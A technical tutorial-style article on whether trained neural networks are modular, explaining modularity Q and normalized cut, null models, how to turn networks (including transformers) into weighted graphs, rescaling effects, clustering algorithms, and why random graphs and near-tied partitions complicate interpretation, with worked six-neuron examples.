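# Testing whether a trained neural network is modular: null models, statistical significance and resolution limits in modularity scores

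## What a modularity score measures and why it needs a baseline

In network science, modularity is the extent to which a network divides into groups of nodes with strong connections within groups and weak connections between them. Researchers have looked for such groups in social networks, food webs and metabolic pathways, where the groups often match functional units. The same analysis applies to an artificial neural network if its neurons are treated as nodes and its learned weights as connections. A modularity score is a single number that measures how cleanly a given division separates the neurons into groups. Work on neural networks mainly uses two scores: modularity Q, which physicists developed to find communities in networks, and the normalized cut, or n-cut, which comes from image segmentation. Both are easy to compute, but a good score is hard to interpret because networks that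 have learned nothing can also score well.

### Why people look for modules in trained networks

One reason to measure modularity is interpretability, which means understanding what a network computes by examining its internals. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) points out that an analyst can understand a modular system by working out what each module does and then combining the results. The paper's measure uses only the learned weights, not the training data or the neurons' activity. A good score therefore does not show that a group of neurons has an identifiable function, though it is a reason to look for one.

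Modularity scores also matter to the search for selection theorems, which are results about what structure an optimization process favours, whether that process is natural selection, an evolutionary algorithm or gradient descent. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) introduces a series of posts on how to measure modularity and which factors select for it in learned systems. Biology suggests two candidate factors. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) studies "modularly varying goals", where the task keeps changing but each new task shares its sub-problems with the earlier ones. The other candidate is a penalty on connections. Testing either idea requires a score that rises when modules form, but not merely because the network has become sparser or its weights more uneven.

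### Graphs, strengths, partitions and null models

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In the simplest graph of a neural network, each neuron is a node, and an edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers if the weight between them is non-zero. The edge weight $A_{ij}$ is the absolute value of that weight, and $A_{ij}=0$ if neurons i and j have no connection. The edges have no direction, so $A_{ij}=A_{ji}$.

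The strength of a neuron is the sum of the weights of its edges, $k_i=\sum_j A_{ij}$. (Filan and colleagues call it the degree, which in an unweighted graph means the number of edges at a node.) Let m be the total edge weight in the graph. Each edge adds its weight to the strengths of two neurons, so the strengths of all the neurons sum to 2m.

A partition divides all the neurons into non-overlapping groups. A null model is a network that keeps chosen properties of the real one, such as its neurons' strengths, and is otherwise random. It shows what the modularity score would be for a network with those properties but no modules.

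Most of the theory was first developed for unweighted graphs. *Analysis of weighted networks* (Newman, 2004) justified extending it to weighted graphs by treating an edge of weight 3, for instance, as three parallel edges of weight 1 and applying the ordinary formula. Fractional weights can be handled by choosing a smaller unit of weight. The argument assumes that no weight is negative, which is one reason for taking absolute values. Newman also warned that edge weights help find groups only if a larger weight means a closer tie. Air traffic between Los Angeles and Tokyo is heavy, for example, but that does not make the two cities close or similar.

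### Modularity Q

Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced Q to solve a practical problem. Their algorithms always returned some division of a network, even of a completely random one, and they needed a way to tell whether the division was any good. The share of edges that fall inside groups does not work as a measure, since putting every node into one group gives a perfect share of 1. Q subtracts the share that one would expect by chance. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as a sum over groups, which in the notation above becomes

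$$Q=\sum_s\left[\frac{w_s}{m}-\left(\frac{K_s}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $w_s$ is the edge weight inside group s and $K_s$ is the total strength of its neurons. The first term is the share of all edge weight that lies inside the group. The second term is the probability that both ends of a connection would land in the group if ends paired up at random. The group has a fraction $K_s/2m$ of all connection ends, so this probability is the square of that fraction.

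An equivalent form runs over pairs of neurons:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\left[A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right]\delta(g_i,g_j)$$

The factor $\delta(g_i,g_j)$ is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a group count. Each such pair contributes its actual edge weight minus its expected edge weight. The sum counts every pair in both orders, which is why the formula divides by 2m rather than m.

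The null model enters the score only through the expected term $k_ik_j/2m$. Informally, if we cut every connection in half, neuron i has loose ends of total weight $k_i$, and neuron j has a fraction $k_j/2m$ of the weight of all loose ends in the graph. If we then rejoin the ends at random, the expected weight between the two neurons is $k_i$ times $k_j/2m$.

Newman (2006), in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices*, derives the same term from explicit requirements. Let $P_{ij}$ be the expected weight between i and j.

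1. Q must be 0 when all nodes sit in one group, since that division contains no information. The expected weights must therefore add up to the actual total, $\sum_{ij}P_{ij}=2m$.
2. Each node should keep its own strength on average, $\sum_jP_{ij}=k_i$.
3. The two ends of an edge attach independently, and the chance of attaching to a node depends only on its strength. $P_{ij}$ must then be a product $f(k_i)f(k_j)$.
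4. Putting the product into the second requirement forces $f(k_i)=Ck_i$ for some constant C. The first requirement then gives $(2mC)^2=2m$, so $C=1/\sqrt{2m}$ and $P_{ij}=k_ik_j/2m$.

The first requirement follows from the meaning of Q, but the other two are choices. A simpler null model would give every pair of nodes the same expected weight, but Newman rejects it because most real networks have a few nodes with far more connections than the others. He allows for other null models where they suit a particular kind of network. Layered neural networks are plausibly such a case, since $k_ik_j/2m$ assigns some expected weight to pairs of neurons that the architecture never connects.

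### Normalized cut

The n-cut starts from a different idea, which is to divide the graph where it is cheapest to cut. The plain version, the minimum cut, looks for the partition with the least edge weight between groups. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains why it disappoints in practice: the cheapest cut often just separates a single node from everything else. The normalized cut, due to Shi and Malik in 2000, divides the weight leaving each group by the group's total strength:

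$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_s\frac{\text{weight leaving group }s}{K_s}$$

With c groups, n-cut runs from 0, where no weight crosses a group boundary, to c, where all of it does, so low values mean well-separated groups. A group made up of a single neuron contributes 1, the maximum for any group, because all of its connection weight goes to other groups. Multiplying every weight in the network by the same number changes neither n-cut nor Q, so a change in either score during training cannot come from overall growth or shrinkage of the weights.

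Published values can differ by a factor of two because von Luxburg's definition has ½ in front of the sum and Filan and colleagues leave it out.

The version without the ½ can be read as a probability, as Filan and colleagues explain in an appendix. Each connection has two ends, and each end is given the connection's full weight. If we pick one of the c groups uniformly at random, then pick a connection end in that group with probability proportional to its weight, the chance that the connection leads out of the group is n-cut divided by c. Because every group is equally likely to be picked, a small group raises the score as much as a large one with the same share of weight leading out.

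Von Luxburg gives a related result for two groups, using a walker that moves randomly between nodes and is more likely to follow heavier edges. The n-cut is the probability that a walker starting in the first group leaves it in one step, plus the same probability for the second group. The stated conditions exclude bipartite graphs, whose nodes fall into two sets with edges only between the sets. A plain layered network is bipartite, with odd layers in one set and even layers in the other, but the one-step calculation still holds because it only requires the walker to start at each node with probability proportional to the node's strength.

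The analyst has to fix the number of groups before minimizing the n-cut, while a search for the highest Q can return any number of groups, including one. The n-cut also favours groups of similar total strength. In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman (2006) makes the more basic objection that minimizing cuts looks for few edges between groups, whereas a good division should have fewer than expected. The n-cut formula has no term for this expectation, so any comparison with chance has to be made separately.

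### Both scores on a six-neuron network

Suppose a small network has two input neurons (1 and 2), two hidden neurons (3 and 4) and two output neurons (5 and 6), and training has produced two parallel tracks. The connections within each track (1–3, 3–5, 2–4 and 4–6) have absolute weight 4. The connections between the tracks (1–4, 2–3, 3–6 and 4–5) have absolute weight 1.

The total edge weight is m = 4×4 + 4×1 = 20, so 2m = 40. Each input and output neuron has strength 4 + 1 = 5, and each hidden neuron has strength 10.

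The good partition follows the tracks, with {1, 3, 5} in one group and {2, 4, 6} in the other. Each group has an internal edge weight of 8, an edge weight of 4 leaving it, and a total strength of 5 + 10 + 5 = 20.

- Q = 2 × [8/20 − (20/40)²] = 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30.
- n-cut = 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.40. Divided by two groups, this gives a 20% chance that a connection end leads out of its group.

The pairwise form gives the same Q. Neurons 1 and 3 are connected with weight 4, against an expected 5×10/40 = 1.25, which is a surplus of 2.75. Neurons 1 and 5 have no connection but an expected weight of 0.625, which is a deficit of 0.625. Over all ordered pairs in the group {1, 3, 5}, including each neuron paired with itself, the actual weights sum to 16 and the expected weights to 10. Each of the two groups therefore has a surplus of 6, so Q = (6 + 6)/40 = 0.30.

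The partition into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} is a bad one, which cuts across the tracks. Each group again has total strength 20, but only 5 units of weight lie inside it and 10 connect it to the other group.

- Q = 2 × [5/20 − (20/40)²] = 0.
- n-cut = 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.00, a 50% chance of leaving.

The connections within these groups have exactly as much total weight as random pairing would give them. Grouping the neurons by layer gives an even lower score, because neurons in the same layer aren't connected to each other.

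| Partition | Weight inside groups | Q | n-cut | Chance that an end leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks: {1, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 6} | 16 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Across the tracks: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} | 10 of 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Layers: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 0 of 20 | −0.375 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

A small change to the weights shows what the normalization does. If we remove the connection 3–6 and lower the weight of 4–6 from 4 to 2, isolating neuron 6 cuts 2 units of weight, while separating the tracks cuts 3, so the minimum cut would isolate neuron 6. The n-cut of that division is 2/2 + 2/32 ≈ 1.06, against 3/19 + 3/15 ≈ 0.36 for the tracks, so minimizing the n-cut still gives the sensible division into tracks.

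### From evolved networks to trained ones

Q came to neural networks through evolutionary biology. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) used mutation and selection to evolve small networks that reported whether both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina" contained a target pattern. Some trials selected only for accuracy, while others also penalized the summed squared length of the connections. After 25,000 generations, the networks evolved with the penalty reached a Q of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for those evolved without it.

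That gap is hard to interpret by itself because the penalized networks had fewer connections, which may explain some of it. Clune and colleagues found that, among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection costs tended to have higher Q regardless of performance. Their comparison of the groups with the task is better evidence. The most modular two-way split separated the left inputs from the right inputs in 56% of the penalized trials and in none of the others.

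Filan and colleagues used the n-cut to test whether networks trained by gradient descent are modular. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), they examined multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks, trained to classify small images and then pruned until 90% of their weights were zero. They note in a footnote that "modular" in the paper does not refer to Q, so its values cannot be compared with the 0.42 of the evolved networks. In the 2021 paper that replaced it, they use the term "clusterability" instead and raise the number of groups from four to twelve.

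### High compared with what?

Newman and Girvan reported that networks with strong community structure typically have a Q between about 0.3 and 0.7, and Newman took values of around 0.3 or more as a usual sign of a good division. The six-neuron network just meets this threshold. But a partition into two groups can never score above 0.5, and the maximum Q also depends on the size of the graph. Fortunato and Barthélemy put the maximum for a connected, unweighted graph with L edges at about 1 − 2/√L, which is 0.80 for 100 edges and 0.98 for 10,000. They add that a value of Q is meaningful only in comparison with random graphs of the same size, some of which score very high.

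Q still needs this comparison even though it subtracts an expected share, because the subtraction corrects for chance only in a single partition chosen in advance. In practice, an algorithm searches many partitions and reports the best it can find, which usually has a higher Q than the average partition, even in a random graph.

The n-cut has the same problem, and published results show how large it is. Under the null model $k_ik_j/2m$, a group with a share $K_s/2m$ of the total strength is expected to have a fraction $1-K_s/2m$ of its strength on edges to other groups. The shares add up to 1, so the expected n-cut of any fixed partition into c groups is c − 1, or 3 for four groups. Yet in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, 200 untrained networks with random weights all scored between 2.3 and 2.45, so the algorithm found groups that looked better than chance even though the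 networks had learned nothing.

The paper's pruned networks trained without dropout on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, had an average n-cut of 2.00. That is a third below the value of 3 from the formula and roughly 13 to 18% below the untrained networks, but only about 2% below copies of the same networks with the weights shuffled within each layer. Whether 2.00 is low, and so a sign of modules, depends on which of these is the right baseline.

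## Turning a trained network into a weighted graph

Before choosing a baseline, the analyst has to turn the network into a graph. The simplest method, with neurons as nodes and absolute weights as edges, suits a plain layered network. It discards biases and the signs and direction of the weights, and it doesn't specify how to represent convolutional filters or attention heads. Some choices about how to build the graph barely affect the score, but others can change which partition scores best, even when the network's behaviour stays the same.

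### The reference recipe

Filan and colleagues' method is a useful reference because it covers both plain and convolutional networks. In a plain network, the nodes include the input pixels and the outputs. Their MNIST networks have 28×28 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs, which makes 784 + 1,024 + 10 = 1,818 nodes. About 43% of the nodes are pixels, and before pruning about half of the edges join a pixel to the first hidden layer. Including the inputs therefore makes much of the score depend on how the first layer groups the pixels.

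A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Filan and colleagues make each hidden channel a node, and leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end. Two channels are connected by a small grid of weights, which is one slice of a filter. They reduce this grid to a single number by adding the absolute values of its weights (the L1 norm). For example, a 3×3 slice that detects vertical edges might have −1s in its left column, 0s in the middle and 1s on the right, which gives an L1 norm of 6 even though the weights sum to 0.

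The main alternative is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which gives more importance to concentrated weights. A slice with a single weight of 3 and a slice with nine weights of 1/3 both have an L1 norm of 3, but their L2 norms are 3 and 1. Filan and colleagues tried both norms and found similar results.

Many convolutional networks also use batch normalization, which divides each channel's output by a running standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the factor is 1, a weight of 0.5 has the effect of a weight of 5. The recipe scales the weights in the same way, so that the edges reflect the signal the next layer receives.

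The graph omits biases because a bias belongs to one neuron and an edge connects two. Adding a node with a constant output of 1, and connecting it to every neuron with that neuron's bias as the edge weight, would include the biases but would also connect all the groups to one another.

Pruning can leave a neuron with no non-zero weights. The recipe drops such a neuron because its strength is zero, so a group containing only that neuron would have an n-cut of 0 divided by 0. Keeping it would not change Q, whichever group it joined. A neuron that has lost all its outgoing weights but kept some incoming ones stays in the graph, even though it can no longer affect the output.

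Small groups of neurons that are almost disconnected cause more trouble. When Filan and colleagues trained networks with L2 regularization, a penalty on squared weights, the n-cut was sometimes close to zero, apparently because a few neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. They retrained these networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero, because they judged that the low value did not describe the bulk of the network. That is reasonable, but it excludes runs based on the score under study. Reporting the group sizes and the number of discarded runs would let readers judge how much this matters.

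### Direction and signs

A layered network passes signals one way, from input to output, but the ordinary undirected modularity score, Q, ignores this direction. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied Q to networks trained by reinforcement learning and found groups that spanned too few layers and did not follow the direction of processing. The paper attributes this to the layered wiring and the large number of connections from each input.

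Q also has a directed form. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) uses it for recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another over time. At its standard setting, the formula is

$$Q_{\text{dir}}=\sum_s\left[\frac{w_s}{m}-\frac{K_s^{\text{out}}K_s^{\text{in}}}{m^2}\right]$$

Here $w_s$ is again the weight inside group s and m the total weight. $K_s^{\text{out}}$ is the total weight of connections that start at the group's neurons, and $K_s^{\text{in}}$ is the total weight of those that end there. The second term is the chance that a random connection both starts and ends in the group.

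In the six-neuron network, the two tracks score 0.30 with either formula because each track has equal incoming and outgoing strength. Grouping the neurons by layer scores −0.25 with the directed formula and −0.375 with the undirected one. Under the directed null model, the expected weight between the two input neurons is zero because neither has incoming connections, but the expected weight directly from inputs to outputs is still positive. The directed score therefore still needs a correction for layers.

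A recurrent network can have different weights in the two directions between a pair of neurons. The simplest way to make its graph undirected is to add the absolute values of the two weights, as *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) does. Weights of 3 in one direction and −1 in the other become a single edge of weight 4.

Taking absolute values treats inhibitory (negative) weights the same as excitatory (positive) ones. This makes sense if a module is a set of neurons that exchange a lot of information, since a negative weight transmits a signal as well as a positive one does, but less sense if a module is a set of neurons that reinforce one another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks in which each neuron had only positive or only negative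 outgoing weights. When trained to choose the stronger of two noisy signals, the networks formed two groups of neurons, each tuned to one signal. Weights were mostly positive within each group and mostly negative between the groups.

To score such networks, Wang and colleagues remove any connection from a neuron to itself and split the weights into a positive graph and a negative graph. They then compute the directed Q of each, using its own strengths and total weight, and subtract one from the other:

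$$Q_{\text{signed}}=Q^{+}-Q^{-}$$

Suppose there are two groups of two neurons. Each neuron excites its partner with weight 2 and inhibits both neurons in the other group with weight −1.

- The positive graph has a total weight of 8, all of it inside the groups, so $Q^{+}=1-2\times(4/8)^2=0.5$.
- The negative graph also has a total weight of 8, none of it inside the groups, so $Q^{-}=0-0.5=-0.5$.
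- The signed Q is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0.

With absolute values, half of the total weight lies inside the two groups. This is exactly the fraction expected under the null model, so Q is 0 and does not reveal the groups, although they are clear under the other convention.

The signed version also has a weakness. The overall strength of inhibition does not affect the score, because each graph uses its own total weight. If the inhibitory weights in the example shrank from 1 to 0.01, the signed Q would still be 1.0, and half of it would come from connections that hardly matter. The absolute version would rise from 0 to 0.49. Reporting both scores shows how much a result depends on how inhibition is treated.

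### The same function with different weights

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. If we also divide its outgoing weights by c, the network computes exactly the same function, but its weighted graph is different.

Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 1 from group A and one outgoing weight of 1 to group B. Its strength is 2, split evenly between the groups. At c = 10 the weights become 10 and 0.1, so only 0.1/10.1, or about 1%, of its strength goes to B. At c = 0.1 the share is about 99%. The network behaves the same at each of these values of c, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer one.

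Rescaling can also change which partition of a whole network scores highest. Suppose hidden neurons 3 and 4 in the six-neuron network are ReLU neurons with no bias, and we rescale neuron 3 by c = 10 and neuron 4 by c = 0.1. Neuron 3 now has large weights on its input side, and neuron 4 has them on its output side. The Q of the division across the tracks, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, rises from 0 to 0.49, which is higher than the Q of the division into tracks.

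| Weights (all three networks compute the same function) | Q, tracks | Q, across the tracks | n-cut, tracks | n-cut, across the tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Neuron 3 rescaled by 10, neuron 4 by 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Normalized | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.40 | 1.18 |

Filan and colleagues had to deal with this when they trained networks with a penalty designed to lower the n-cut. Weights close to zero are cheap to cut, so training could reduce the penalty by rescaling neurons, without making the network more modular in any real sense. Their remedy was to fix the scale of every hidden neuron after each training step, working through the layers in order:

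1. Compute x, the square root of the sum of squares of the neuron's incoming weights and bias.
2. Multiply the incoming weights and the bias by √2/x (unless x is zero).
3. Multiply the outgoing weights by x/√2.

This is itself a rescaling, so the network's function stays the same. Any earlier factor c also multiplies x, so it cancels. The original and rescaled versions of the six-neuron network both get the weights in the last row of the table, and with those weights the tracks are again the better division.

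With this normalization in place, the penalty still lowered the average n-cut of small pruned networks from 7.11 to 5.51, while test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Part of the drop in n-cut may still be due to scale, because the normalization was used only in training with the penalty.

Normalization makes the score reproducible, but the choice of scale is still a convention. Filan and colleagues chose √2 to suit a standard method of setting a ReLU network's starting weights, which is unrelated to modularity. In the six-neuron network, both hidden neurons have an input norm of √17 (about 4.1) before normalization, so the first and last rows of the table differ only in the norm they use. Even so, the division across the tracks scores 0 in one and −0.08 in the other.

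Fixing the norm of the incoming weights is another arbitrary choice. For the neuron between groups A and B, this gives an incoming weight of 1.41 and an outgoing weight of 0.71, so a third of the neuron's strength goes to B. Fixing the norm of the outgoing weights at √2 instead would make B's share two thirds. The bias also affects the result, even though it has no edge in the graph. If the same neuron had a bias of 7, x would be about 7.1 and the normalized weights would be 0.2 and 5, so 96% of the neuron's strength would go to B.

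For ordinarily trained networks, Filan and colleagues report n-cuts computed without normalizing the weights this way. Ordinary training does not reward a low n-cut, so it does not favor rescaling that lowers the score, but it can still affect scale. An L2 penalty on the weights is smallest when each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm, so networks trained with and without the penalty may differ in scale as well as in structure. A simple precaution is to compute the score under several normalizations and distrust any partition that scores best under only one.

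### Graphs of transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, need a different way of building the graph. Their main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and the neurons of multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. These all read from and add to a shared vector called the residual stream. A head in the first layer can therefore directly influence a head in the fifth, and no single weight measures the strength of that influence.

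Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, derives an edge from the matrix W with which one component writes to the stream and the matrix R with which a later component reads from it:

$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. C runs from 0 to 1, and for two neurons it is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. If one neuron writes (3, 4) and another reads (1, 0), C is 3/(5×1) = 0.6. Multiplying the first neuron's output weights by 10 gives 30/(50×1), which is still 0.6.

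Rescaling therefore doesn't affect C, but C also discards real differences in strength. A neuron that writes almost nothing can have a C close to 1. A positive C also means little by itself, since two components with random orientations will overlap slightly. The average of C² in that case is 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has a width of 768, so its chance level of C is about 0.036. Wang compares every pair with this level and finds that, across the models studied, 70 to 89% of head pairs are far from it, some above and some below. Each pair of heads also has three values of C, because one head can affect where another attends in two ways and can also affect what the other copies. A graph with a single edge per pair therefore requires choosing how to reduce these three values to one.

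Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, builds a graph from activity instead. The nodes are neurons in the last MLP layer of two language models, and the edges are correlations between the neurons' activations over 1,000 pieces of text, leaving out correlations weaker than 0.1. Neurons in the same layer have no weights between them, so this graph would have no edges under the reference recipe. Liu tested whether neurons with an unusually large effect on the prediction of rare words form clusters. Their signed Q was between 0.03 and 0.11, not significantly higher than that of randomly chosen neurons. This is evidence against clusters of co-active neurons within one layer, but it doesn't show whether modules extend across layers.

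A third approach uses whole weight matrices as nodes. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, pruned language models separately for 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT label the skills the questions require. Two matrices have a strong edge if both keep many of their weights when the model is pruned for questions that need the same skills. The edge measures shared use, so two matrices can have a strong edge without exchanging information. When Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned only the matrices in a skill-related group, accuracy was not clearly better than when they fine-tuned a random set of the same size.

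### Weights and information flow

All weight-based graphs face the objection that a module is supposed to exchange little information with the rest of the system, while a weight only shows how strongly a signal would pass if there were one. Suppose a ReLU neuron has five inputs between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −6. Its total input is never positive, so it never fires, yet its outgoing weights count in full. Changing the bias to 0 would let the neuron fire but leave the reference graph unchanged. Similarly, some pixels near the border of MNIST images are black in every training image, so the weights from them transmit nothing, but the graph still includes those weights as edges.

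Measuring how much information two neurons' activity shares does not show whether one sends signals to the other. Two parts of a network that never exchange a signal can still have correlated activity because their inputs are correlated. Detecting whether signals pass between neurons requires setting one neuron's activity artificially and observing how the others respond, for many neurons and many inputs. This takes a lot of computation, and the result depends on the choice of inputs.

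The best reply to the objection is that a weight-based score takes little compute, needs no data and can be checked against function afterwards. Wang scored about 630 million pairs of components in GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Wang then tested a group of heads found from the weights, and disabling it removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. The grouping used no information about behaviour, so the test was an independent check on it.

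Such a check works only for groups found in the graph, and a division may be only faintly visible in the weights. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization*, recurrent networks trained to keep the activity of two groups of neurons independent had a weight-based Q of 0.088. This was clearly higher than the Q of about zero for networks trained without this objective, but lower than the modularity of the first networks' activity.

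## Searching for the best partition, and why random graphs also score well

The analyst next needs a partition to score. Trying every partition is practical only for tiny graphs. The six-neuron network has 203 partitions, but a graph of 133 nodes can be divided into just two groups in about 5 × 10³⁹ ways. Finding the highest Q is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large graph. McDiarmid and Skerman (2019) note in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* that even guaranteeing a result within a fixed factor of the maximum is NP-hard. Minimizing the n-cut is also hard. Analysts therefore use heuristics, which usually find a good partition quickly but cannot guarantee the best one.

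### Louvain and Leiden

The most common heuristic for Q is the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel and colleagues published in 2008. It has four steps:

1. Put every neuron in a group of its own.
2. Go through the neurons in random order. For each one, calculate how Q would change if it moved to a neighbour's group, and make the best move if that raises Q. Keep going round until no single move helps.
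3. Turn each group into a single node. The edge between two of these nodes gets the total weight between the two groups, and the weight inside a group becomes a loop from its node to itself.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller graph until Q stops rising.

Each calculation in step 2 is cheap because it involves only one neuron and one group. If neuron i is on its own and has edges of total weight $w_{is}$ to group s, joining the group changes Q by

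$$\Delta Q=\frac{w_{is}}{m}-\frac{k_iK_s}{2m^2}$$

In the six-neuron network, m is 20. Neuron 1 has strength 5, and its neighbours are neurons 3 and 4, each with strength 10. Joining neuron 3 changes Q by 4/20 − 50/800 = 0.1375, while joining neuron 4 changes it by 1/20 − 50/800 = −0.0125, so neuron 1 joins neuron 3. Neuron 2 joins neuron 4 for the same reason. Neurons 3 and 4 then stay where they are. Moving neuron 5 into {1, 3} raises Q by 4/20 − 75/800 ≈ 0.106, and moving neuron 6 into {2, 4} raises it by the same amount. These four moves raise Q from −0.1875, its value when every neuron is alone, to 0.30. The next round has only two nodes, one for each track, and merging them would lower Q to 0, so the algorithm stops.

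Louvain never makes a move that lowers Q, so it can get stuck at a partition that a larger rearrangement would improve but no single move would. The order in which it visits the neurons affects where it gets stuck.

The algorithm can also return a group that isn't connected. Suppose one neuron links two halves of a group, and the algorithm then moves that neuron to another group. The halves no longer share any edge, but step 3 merges them into a single node, and the algorithm can't separate them later. Such a partition is never the best, because separating the halves would lose no internal weight and would lower the expected share.

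Traag, Waltman and van Eck designed the Leiden algorithm to fix this fault. Before step 3, it splits each group into single nodes and merges only those that are well connected to one another, so one group may become several connected subgroups. These subgroups become the nodes of the smaller graph, and they start the next round in their old groups but can move separately. Leiden always produces connected groups, but it is still a heuristic, and its result depends on the random seed.

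### Spectral clustering

For the n-cut, the usual method is spectral clustering, which Filan and colleagues used on their networks. It turns each neuron into a point in space and then groups nearby points:

1. Divide each edge weight by the strength of the neuron it starts from. The result, $P_{ij}=A_{ij}/k_i$, is the probability that a random walker at neuron i steps to neuron j.
2. Form the matrix L = I − P, where I is the identity matrix, and find the c eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, where c is the chosen number of groups. An eigenvector here is a list with one number per neuron, which L only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue.
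3. Use each neuron's c numbers as its coordinates.
4. Group the points with k-means. This algorithm places c centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

If the graph consisted of c parts with no edges between them, all the neurons in a part would map to the same point. Weak edges between the parts spread the points only slightly, so k-means can still separate the parts.

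In the six-neuron network with two groups, the first eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, so it doesn't help separate them. The second is +1 on one track and −1 on the other. A walker at neuron 1 stays on its track with probability 0.8 and changes track with probability 0.2, so the second eigenvector's average value after one step is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and its eigenvalue is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

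The eigenvalues also limit how good a partition can be, since no division into c groups has an n-cut below the sum of the c smallest eigenvalues. Here the sum is 0 + 0.4, which equals the n-cut of the tracks, so the tracks are the best two-way division. In larger networks, the best n-cut found is usually above this limit. The result of the k-means step depends on where the centres start, so spectral clustering also needs several runs.

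*Modularity and random graphs*, a later survey by McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), gives a similar limit for Q, equal to the largest distance between 1 and any eigenvalue except the first. A plain layered network is bipartite, so it always has an eigenvalue of 2. The limit is therefore 1, which rules out no value of Q.

### Different partitions with almost the same score

Even a perfect search might not show which neurons belong together, because several partitions can tie for the highest Q. Suppose twelve nodes form a ring, each with an edge to the next. Three groups of four neighbours contain 9 of the 12 edges, compared with an expected share of 1/3, so Q is 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42. Four groups of three contain 8 edges, compared with an expected share of 1/4, which also gives 0.42. The groups of four can start at four different points on the ring and the groups of three at three, so seven partitions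 tie.

Exact ties in Q require symmetry, but near-ties are common. In a network with 20 clear modules of equal strength, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/20² = 0.005. There are more than 13 million ways to merge four separate pairs, and each resulting partition has a Q within 0.02 of the original. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2010) found that the number of high-scoring partitions typically grows exponentially with network size and that there is often no clear maximum. In three metabolic networks, even the largest modules contained different nodes from one high-scoring partition to another.

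The usual measure of agreement between two partitions is the adjusted Rand index. It looks at all pairs of nodes and asks whether each pair shares a group. Let T be the number of pairs, $S_1$ and $S_2$ the numbers that share a group in the first and second partitions, and S the number that do so in both. Then

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(S_1+S_2)-E},\qquad E=\frac{S_1S_2}{T}$$

E is the expected value of S when the groups keep their sizes but their members are assigned at random. Identical partitions score 1, random ones score 0 on average, and scores can be negative.

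For example, shifting the ring's division into three groups of four by two places gives a second partition with exactly the same Q. Of the 66 pairs of nodes, each partition puts 18 together, and 6 are together in both, compared with 18×18/66 = 4.9 expected by chance. The adjusted Rand index is therefore only (6 − 4.9)/(18 − 4.9) = 0.08. The unadjusted index, the share of pairs on which the partitions agree, is 64%, mostly because two random nodes are usually in different groups.

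Other measures of agreement can mislead in the same way. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, studied mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. They grouped experts that the router often selects together, then compared the groups before and after further training using normalized mutual information, which does not correct for chance. Forcing the router to follow scrambled preferences during training on mathematics gave an average accuracy of 3.6, compared with 28.3 under their own method, but slightly higher agreement between the groups (0.642 against 0.631). Lee and colleagues attribute this to the measure's poor resolution on weakly clustered graphs.

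The maximum Q is more stable than the partition that achieves it. McDiarmid and Skerman show that deleting a fraction x of the edges in an unweighted graph changes the maximum by less than 2x. Deleting 1% of the edges changes it by less than 0.02, even if the best partition becomes completely different, so a reproducible Q is not evidence that the groups are reproducible.

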